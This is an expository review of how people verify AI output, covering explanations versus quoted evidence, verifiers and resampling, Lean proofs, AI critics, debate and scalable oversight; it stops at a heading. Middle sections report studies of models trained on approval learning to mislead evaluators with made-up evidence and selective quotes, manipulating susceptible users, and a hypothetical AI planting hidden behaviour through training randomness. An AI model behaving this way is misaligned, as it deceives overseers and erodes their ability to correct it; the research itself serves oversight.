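| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Seconds per entry | 46 | 33 | 25 |

(The first two rows are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming exactly 30% of the entries were wrong.) The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people given explanations missed more than half of the errors. They were about as confident as the others. They also placed more trust in the AI that had filled in the table, even though they believed the explanations came from a different AI.

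The experiment made it hard for explanations to help participants. Irons and colleagues told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. In fact, the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Participants who believed what they were told had good reason to accept an answer that came with a confident justification. The result is most relevant to people who ask a chatbot to explain an answer and then treat the explanation as a check on it.

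### Why a verdict invites agreement

People can compare a quotation from a source with the claim they are checking. If the claim gives a bridge's opening year as 1932 and the quotation gives 1937, they can see the mistake whatever the AI concluded. If the AI provides only a verdict, they can accept it, but they can't test it without finding evidence of their own.

Signal detection theory can separate these effects. Each AI verdict or table entry is treated as a candidate that people either agree or disagree with, even if they answered without seeing the verdict. The table shows how often they agreed with wrong candidates and, under the usual bell-curve assumptions, how well they could tell right candidates from wrong ones.

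| What people saw | Agreed with wrong candidates | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot sentences:** no help | 39% | 0.9 |
| Quoted evidence | 36% | 1.2 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 55% | 1.0 |
| **Wikipedia claims:** no help | 51% | 0.3 |
| Ten passages | 46% | 0.9 |
| Explanation with verdict | 65% | 0.7 |
| **Animal articles:** full article | 26% | 2.0 |
| Three passages | 19% | 1.9 |
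| Explanation | 59% | 1.8 |

Quotations and passages helped people tell right candidates from wrong ones in the two experiments that had an unaided group. Explanations also helped, probably because they repeat some of the evidence, but less. Explanations and source material differed more in how readily people agreed with the candidates. In all three experiments, people who saw an explanation accepted many more wrong candidates than people who saw only source material, even though they were nearly as good at telling right from wrong. These figures come from group averages, so small differences in how well people told right from wrong may mean nothing.

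The effort needed to check an answer also matters. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies of how people respond to AI errors in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They argue that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also found that general warnings about AI mistakes had weak and mixed effects, as in the DeepMind experiment.

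People may not check an answer even when a source is available. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. But in earlier experiments that gave people links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% clicked on them.

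People look at evidence far more often when it is easy to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Two documents were one click away in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Adding an explanation reduced this share from 83%, among people who saw only a verdict and the AI's level of certainty, to between 55% and 57%.

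Explanations did not make these participants significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict. They used about 36% of the wrong verdicts overall, with or without an explanation. One reason may be that the explanations pointed to particular parts of the documents, which made them easier to check. Participants could also choose "do more research" instead of saying whether a claim was true. People who doubt a verdict may be more willing to reject it when they don't have to give their own answer.

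### When selected evidence misleads

The AI chooses which quotations a person sees, and that choice can mislead them even if every quotation is genuine. Suppose a claim is false, and that of ten web pages about it, eight contradict it and two repeat it. Three pages picked at random have a 1 in 15 chance of including both mistaken pages. A system that has wrongly judged the claim true and looks for support can include both every time.

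Cutting a quotation can also distort its meaning. One claim in Warren and colleagues' experiment was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The passage it came from said this might be true of a badly placed windmill, but that one on a good site could generate that much within three years. A checker who saw only the first half would find word-for-word support for a false claim.

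The DeepMind result is only partly reassuring on this point. The quotations came from a run of the AI that had reached the same verdict as the majority of runs. When that verdict was wrong, people saw quotations chosen by a run that had also reached the wrong verdict, yet they did no worse than without help. But the full search results were also on the screen, so people could find material that the AI had not quoted. Some of the quotations may also have been sound even though the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. And the AI was not specifically trying to persuade anyone.

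That could change if developers train a model on the judgements of people who read the evidence it selects. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable human feedback may reward output that only looks good. Training could then reward quotations that win agreement even if they give a false picture. None of these experiments tested a system that deliberately chose genuine quotations to support a false claim.

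Incomplete evidence can mislead even when it isn't slanted. In Si and colleagues' study, the ten passages contained everything needed to judge a claim 81.5% of the time. When something was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, and people also did worse, whichever kind of help they had. One participant accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times when the passages mentioned only a few tours.

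People with incomplete evidence can also become too suspicious. Irons and colleagues found that when the answer was a list or a summary, such as the threats to an animal, participants with three passages accepted fewer answers than those with the full article. One sentence can confirm a place name, but the contents of a list or summary may be spread across several passages, so people may need the whole article to check it.

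Checkers could protect themselves by searching for contrary evidence, or a separate system could do it for them. Si and colleagues tested a version of this by having ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. When ChatGPT's usual single explanation was wrong, people were right 56% of the time with both arguments, compared with 35% with the single explanation. When the single explanation was right, showing both arguments lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%, partly because ChatGPT could argue persuasively for false claims. In one argument, it moved a baseball manager from fifth to third place in a historical ranking.

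### The effort of correcting an error

People who find an error may still let it through if reporting it takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each person saw ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, while the rest also had to type the right value for any figure they marked incorrect.

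People who had to type a correction accepted more of the AI's wrong figures but rejected fewer of its right ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly made people less willing to call a figure wrong. Having to find the right value may also have made some of them realise that the AI's figure was correct.

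If missed errors are worse than unnecessary rechecks, a company could let checkers flag a figure with one click and have someone else find the right value.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of the changes to the task. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. The more sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who liked AI accepted wrong figures more often. The sceptics also rejected more figures that were right. Their readiness to object improved their accuracy because four of the seven figures were wrong, but it might not have done so if only one figure in twenty had been wrong.

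Offering money for accuracy made no clear difference. Beck and colleagues promised half of the participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this did not improve their accuracy. Jain and colleagues offered some of their raters double pay for getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed the verdict when it was wrong.

Difficulty probably explains many of the checkers' mistakes better than lack of effort does. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those in which the AI had apparently taken a number from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which emissions to count, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

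## Generating many answers and checking them

A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times, with enough randomness that its answers differ. Taking the most common answer, as the DeepMind fact-checker did, works only if the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong one. A verifier that judges each answer separately can pick out a correct answer even if it is rare.

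If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of being right, coverage after *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a *p* of 1%, coverage is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues measured coverage on real software problems. An open model solved 15.9% of them when given one attempt and 56% when given 250. If all the problems had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have solved practically every one, so the model must have had almost no chance on many of them. For the problems it did solve, someone still has to find a correct attempt among the 250.

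### A verifier that makes no mistakes

In mathematics, a program can check the answers. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language, precisely enough for a computer to check whether each step follows from the ones before, so a wrong proof fails however persuasive it is.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture says that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time, so it is usually much less concentrated than at its peak. Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI's model produced the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI published both. The result also settles two other well-known problems,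 the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension.

Failed attempts do little harm when the verifier is exact, since they use up only computing time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the withdrawn papers had a sign error and that none had come with Lean code.

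### What people still have to check

A Lean proof can be far too long for anyone to read. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes translating a classic theorem about fluid flow into 414,000 lines of Lean code in roughly 48 hours. Lean checks the proof, so people need to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, and judge whether these match what the mathematicians meant. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI system writes all the code.

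Xena gives an example of how a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A two-line version in Lean looks right but lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false.

This mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. Zhang (2026), in *Sage*, warns that Lean accepts translations that leave out a condition, change a bound or are true only because nothing meets their conditions. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square", for example, has a valid proof because no such primes exist. Zhang built a system that looks for these errors of meaning as well as errors in the code. Within four tries, it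 produced a translation that passed both checks for 87% of 175 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 19% for an earlier model.

Sometimes the statement itself is too long to check easily. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in one of the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

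Readers can also misunderstand what the code covers. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

A formalization can depart from the written text in its proof as well as in its statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow does not follow the written proof it came with. If the Lean statement is faithful, the theorem is still true, but someone who reads the written proof to learn why may be studying an argument that nobody has checked. They also proved that no program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. A person can still settle what a particular theorem means,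 most easily by asking whoever wrote it. Blanchet (2026), in *PaperFormalizer*, presents a system that stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading.

### A verifier that makes some mistakes

Most verifiers are not exact. Programmers test code on a limited number of inputs, and a language model or a person who grades answers will pass some wrong ones. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers is right, and the verifier passes right answers at rate *s* and wrong ones at rate *f*, its rate of false acceptance. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways. The verifier passes a right answer with probability *ps*, passes a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, or rejects the answer, in which case the model tries again from the same position. The first answer to pass is therefore right with probability

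*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right. The table uses a verifier that passes 90% of right answers.

| Share of answers right | Wrong answers passed | Accepted answers that are right | Average attempts until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
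| 10% | 10% | 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 1% | 91% | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 48% | 53 |

Harder questions require a better verifier because fewer of the generated answers are right. If 10% of answers are right, accepted answers reach 95% accuracy only if the verifier passes no more than about one wrong answer in 190. If 1% are right, the limit is about one in 2,100. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, even the first target requires a discriminability of 3.8. The best human checkers in the fact-checking experiments reached about 2.

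Such a checker could still do well by being very strict, because rejecting a right answer only means that another attempt is needed. Suppose discriminability is 2 and 10% of answers are right. A checker who passes 90% of right answers also passes 24% of wrong ones, and 30% of accepted answers are right. If the checker is strict enough to pass only half of the right answers, 71% of accepted answers are right. Passing only a tenth of the right answers raises this to 96%, but it then takes about 96 attempts on average to get an accepted answer.

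But this assumes the bell curves are accurate at their far ends, where almost no wrong answer looks as good as the best right ones. Strong lures break that assumption, and a model that makes hundreds of attempts has more chances to produce one. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write many solutions to school maths problems and took the one a second model rated highest. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, because the extra solutions included wrong ones that the second model rated too highly.

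#### When errors are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to be right and that the verifier's mistakes are independent across attempts. Neither assumption is usually true across a whole set of questions.

The 10% success rate in the top row of the table could be an average, with the model right 19% of the time on half of the questions and 1% on the others. If the model makes one attempt at each question, half of the accepted answers are right, as before. If it keeps trying on every question until an answer is accepted, 68% of accepted answers are right on the easier questions and 8% on the harder ones, or 38% overall. The share falls because the extra attempts go mostly to the harder questions, where an accepted answer is usually wrong.

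In a 2024 study, Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had models write short programs until one passed a benchmark's few tests, then used a larger set of tests to check whether it worked. Weaker models' programs more often passed the first tests without being correct. As a result, no number of attempts could bring a weak enough model up to the accuracy a strong one achieved in one. If a wrong program does harm, the best number of attempts could be below ten, even if computing were free.

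Clustering in the verifier's mistakes can have the opposite effect. Suppose 10% of answers are right and the verifier accepts 10% of the wrong ones. It might make occasional random slips on every question, in which case accepted answers are right about half the time. Or it might be perfect on nine questions in ten and accept every wrong answer on the tenth, perhaps because its tests miss one type of bug. Accepted answers are then right 91% of the time, because the errors are limited to the questions the verifier can't judge. The average false acceptance rate is therefore not enough to predict how well resampling will work.

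Combining several weak verifiers can produce a strong one if they make different mistakes. If an answer must pass two independent verifiers like the one in the top row, 81% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones get through, which raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 50% to 90%. If the second verifier always agrees with the first, it adds nothing. Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) combined many imperfect verifiers, giving more weight to those they estimated to be more accurate. Using the combined scores to choose among a Llama model's answers gave an average of 87.7% on reasoning and maths tests, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model of the time.

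### Training a model on its checkers' approval

So far the model's answers have not depended on the verifier. But developers also train models on verifiers' judgements, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Its ratings can rise because it is right more often, which raises *p*, or because its wrong answers are more convincing, which raises *f*.

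Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happened with two small models that are now several generations old. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers had people judge answers the models gave before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without telling them which were which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per question and could run their own tests.

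Training on live human approval would have been too expensive, so the researchers used substitutes. For the passages, they trained one reward model on people's earlier judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded programs for passing the benchmark's two simplest tests, because students in a pilot had typically written only two or three simple tests of their own. Passing those two tests predicted a student's verdict almost as well as another student's verdict did.

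| | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. If half of the answers are right and evaluators approve 70% of those, the rise in approval of wrong answers from 41.0% to 65.1% lowers the share of approved answers that are right from 63% to 52%.

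In the top row, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model reportedly made up evidence, quoted selectively and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, while still passing the evaluators' tests. The three-minute limit probably made the readers easier to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, which is far more than most people can read in that time, so the readers had to rely on the model's account of the text.

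Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading answers with a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these answers.

The study's evidence is weaker than it looks from the figures. In 2025, Micah Carroll and colleagues reported serious bugs in its code that had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no sign that training had made the model more misleading. They did not dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive for a model to mislead.

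There are other signs that it can. In a 2024 study by Marcus Williams, Carroll and others, models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the susceptible ones, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had become too flattering. It said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

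An exact verifier leaves much less room for this. Training against Lean can't produce a convincing false proof, but it could reward a model for finding loopholes in a badly written statement or in Lean itself. Lean's developers described a serious bug in it in August 2026. A developer who trains a model against Lean should therefore have someone else write the statements.

### Is checking easier than producing?

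The case for scalable oversight depends on checking being easier than producing. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, made this argument while helping to lead research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It has four steps:

1. In many fields, judging work is easier than producing it.
2. Alignment research is probably one of those fields.
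3. People can therefore tell good alignment research by AI systems from bad, and can use their judgements to train those systems.
4. AI systems that do such research well can help to align more capable ones, so people don't have to solve the whole problem themselves.

#### The evidence from other fields

Leike gives five examples of checking being easier than producing. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP, which would mean that for many problems, finding a solution is much harder than checking one. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well. Buyers can compare phones they could never build, employers can judge their staff's work in far less time than it takes to do, and scientists can review one another's papers.

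The formal case that finding an answer can be harder than checking one remains strong, although the gap has narrowed. Along with the local smoothing proof, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow some of these searches have to be. The disproof implies that faster methods exist, but they may still be much slower than checking, and whether P equals NP remains open.

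The evidence from scientific reviewing is less clear. Leike points out that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, may take over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet two committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. But they would agree 62.5% of the time even if each accepted a random quarter of the papers. Two committees can also wrongly accept the same weak paper, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Leike claims only that it is easier to judge whether a paper will get into NeurIPS than to write one that does.

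He also gives counterexamples. Without a laboratory, buyers can't tell whether a food supplement contains what its label promises, and the market is full of poor ones. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether somebody else's is genuine. Anyone can turn a photo of a dog into a hash, a string of characters that works like a fingerprint of the file, but it is impossible to tell from the hash that the photo showed a dog.

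The last example becomes easy if the producer hands over the photo, since the checker can hash it and compare the hashes. A producer often knows something that would make checking easy, such as the factors of a large number or the steps of a proof. Lean is the strictest example, because it rejects any theorem that comes without a complete proof. For supplements and signatures, the producer has nothing comparable to hand over.

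#### Wentworth and Christiano

In December 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that checking an answer is not generally easier than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that stops, but no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, replied that people who delegate work don't have to judge every possible case. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one that is barely over, he can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring it to a millionth of an inch. If he asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one he gets will, he can send it back. In effect, he recommends the strict checker described above, who rejects everything doubtful because another attempt takes little effort.

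Wentworth answered that the real difficulty is an adversary. Someone who wants to get a flawed program past the checker will submit one that looks fine and hides the flaw, rather than a borderline case. The checker then has to search the whole program for a flaw that the attacker needs to hide in only one place. Strictness doesn't help much, since the flawed program looks as good as a sound one. Leike accepts the danger and gives an example from his own field. A malicious AI could plant a hidden behaviour in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would see nothing wrong with the code. A reviewer also couldn't safely run suspect code to see what it does, so rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

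Christiano responded by separating finding a flaw from confirming it. It may be very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a particular hole once someone points it out. AI systems could point out the holes, which is an idea behind using AI critiques to help human judges. Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce a vulnerability that people would find very hard to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

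Wentworth replied that we would seldom notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of examples proves little. He suggested jury trials as indirect evidence, since juries are unreliable even though lawyers on each side point out the flaws in the other's case. That evidence is weak, because jurors can go wrong for many other reasons. Another participant raised the more serious problem that confirming and fixing one flaw after another does not establish that none remain, which is what a person who wants to run the program needs to know. The confidence a clean report deserves depends on how likely the AI system searching for flaws would have been to find one and report it.

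#### Judging alignment research

Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about whether alignment research is easy enough to judge. Wentworth argued that checking is easy in mathematics and physics because their concepts are precise and hold up when people try to exploit them. In his view, alignment has no comparably precise definition of concepts such as what a person wants, so a system that optimises for any available measure is likely to satisfy the measure and miss the goal. Christiano doubted that this was the main problem for alignment research. He placed the field somewhere between mathematics and subjects in which everything rests on complicated judgements, and pointed out that even a precise new concept is easier to recognise as good than to invent.

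In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research into kinds of work that differ in how easy they are to judge. Some of it is ordinary experimental science, such as testing whether a training method makes a model more honest, and people have a good record of evaluating that kind of work. Conceptual work is harder to judge, because often people can only test it by thinking about it, and researchers disagree about which existing work is good. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of judging the rest.

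He also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Scientists who read a colleague's paper usually have reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right, and they check it less closely than a stranger's. They may not have that reason with an AI system, particularly if its training rewarded it for winning approval. The record of people checking one another's research may therefore make AI-written research look easier to check than it is.

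## Critiques and debate as help for human judges

A reviewer who approves a program or a summary is saying that it has no serious flaw. Reviewers seldom have a list of possible flaws, so they have to think of them, which is an open search much like recall. If an AI system reports that line 40 of the program fails when the input is empty, the reviewer only has to judge whether that is true. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, distinguished finding a flaw from confirming it, as Christiano did, but added that the AI might not find every bug.

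The candidates here are flaws. Coverage is the share of real flaws that the AI names, and the flaws it invents are lures. The break-even formula applies again, with *a1* as the reviewer's chance of accepting a real flaw that the AI has named and *a0* as the chance of finding one that the AI has not named. Unlike a doctor, who can stop looking after finding the right diagnosis on a list, a reviewer who confirms one flaw still has to look for others.

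### Planted flaws

To measure whether critiques help, researchers need to know what is wrong with the work. Leike recommended taking a real answer, planting a subtle flaw in it, and counting how often people find the flaw with and without help.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a language model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to list everything wrong with a summary, and showed some of them eight critiques, with the ones the model rated most helpful at the top. Other people had written some of the summaries to be misleading, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. The checkers found that flaw 27% of the time without the critiques and 45% of the time with them.

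The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each reported flaw was real. They accepted 73% of the flaws reported by people without help and 71% of those reported by people with help, so the critiques hardly changed the share of false alarms. But people with help reported more flaws, both valid (0.96 per summary instead of 0.62) and invalid (about 0.39 instead of 0.23, calculated from the other figures).

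Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives one possible reason. The models were better at detecting flawed answers than at describing the flaws, and this gap did not seem to shrink in larger models. It may therefore help reviewers to see the model's overall rating of an answer as well as its critiques, since a low rating is a reason to keep looking even when no critique is convincing.

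#### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that criticises code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The researchers paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train the critic.

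Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed code without help and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. When the code contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the unaided contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

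CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. It is hard to reduce invented bugs without missing real ones, because a longer critique is more likely to include both. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own.

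In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led to a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison may overstate how useful the critiques were, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% has no such restriction. If CriticGPT had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, both methods would have found six bad answers in every hundred.

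#### How many alarms are false

Both studies used models now several generations old, and newer ones invent fewer flaws, at least in simple code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six models review short programs. They wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and fix it. Farrag was repeating an earlier study, in which the average was 60.7%, and found that the earlier study's code never ran the tests in one benchmark. Some of the flaws it counted as invented may therefore have been real.

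Even a low rate of invented flaws matters when most of the work is sound. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs are buggy. At the rates Farrag measured, models that explain and fix would reject nearly all 10, plus about five correct programs, so about two-thirds of the rejections would be right. If only one program in 100 were buggy, only about one rejection in seven would be right. A reviewer who sees many false alarms has good reason to become stricter about accepting reported flaws, and may then dismiss a real one.

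### Reviewers who look where the AI points

CriticGPT's human partners seldom added comments, which suggests that a critique may replace part of a person's own search. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 professional developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small programs that each contained one to seven planted flaws. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch, started some from a review by GPT-4, and started others from a list of all the planted flaws, which the researchers had written but presented as an AI's work.

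| | From scratch | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws in the starting review (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted flaws in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code that drew a comment | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews did not help developers find more of the planted flaws. GPT-4 caught 42% of them. If the developers had accepted all of those and found half of the remaining 58%, the same rate as when they searched from scratch, they would have found about 71%. They found 50%, which implies that they caught only about one in seven of the flaws GPT-4 missed. In the formula, 42% was roughly the break-even coverage.

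When developers started from GPT-4's review, they commented on fewer parts of the code, and different developers tended to comment on the same parts. Both are signs that the review narrowed their search. On its own, the 50% could also mean that GPT-4 named the easy flaws, which developers would have found anyway, and left the hard ones.

GPT-4's reviews led developers to report more problems overall, but most of the extra ones were minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two other developers rated the planted flaws 2.2 on average and the other problems GPT-4 raised 1.6. GPT-4 also missed some flaws, such as an error in a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

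The developers kept 89% of GPT-4's comments and nearly everything on the complete list. That list contained no invented flaws, so the result shows that they were willing to accept an AI's correct criticisms, but not whether they could have spotted false ones. Neither kind of starting review saved time, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code.

#### Reviews at work

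Studies of developers at work also suggest that AI reviews miss issues and take effort to check. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers reported that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 proposed code changes at a company. Developers acted on many automated comments but took longer on average to finish with each change.

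Developers also adopted suggestions from AI agents less often than those from human reviewers (16.6% versus 56.5%) in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). These rates don't show how many of the rejected suggestions were wrong, since developers may have ignored good ones or found them too minor.

Extra material can slow reviewers down even when it is meant for someone else. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into proposed fixes. Reviewers who saw the fixes took longer because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta hid the fixes unless reviewers clicked to see them.

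AI critics can be most useful where people would not have looked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI systems had read the papers' code as well as the text, and one scientist commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code to find a problem that one of the systems reported. Some scientists used another AI system, Claude Code, to check whether a reported flaw was real. This is quicker than reading the code, but it means trusting a second AI to check the first, and the two may make the same mistake.

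### Debate and consultancy

A critic that attacks everything can make sound work look bad. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers. They hoped honest debaters would usually win, because lying should be harder than refuting a lie.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

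There are good reasons to expect a rival answer to weaken anchoring. In a debate, the other side raises objections that the judge of a consultancy would have to think of alone. Repetition and fluent prose make a single answer more believable, but in a debate both answers benefit from them. A judge who tends to agree with whatever they read also can't agree with both debaters.

Signal detection theory gives an estimate of how much debate could help. With a discriminability of 1 and a halfway criterion, a judge correctly assesses about 69% of single answers, and picks the right answer about 76% of the time when choosing between a right one and a wrong one. A persuasive consultant can lower the first figure by making the judge more willing to agree, but that willingness doesn't affect the second. These figures assume that the argument for the wrong answer is no more convincing in a debate than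 in a consultancy. A skilled debater might make it more convincing by also attacking the right answer.

#### When debaters have evidence the judge lacks

The early experiments used questions about short stories that the judges had not read. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make human judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. Judges made many of their errors in consultancies because the consultant had obscured the relevant passages. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped judges who couldn't see the story, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

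Some of this benefit may come from evidence rather than argument. A debater who quotes a story hidden from the judge gives the judge evidence, much as the AI in the DeepMind fact-checking study did when it picked out quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the text too. That case matters more for scalable oversight, since people who supervise a capable AI may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it.

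#### Judges with strong opinions

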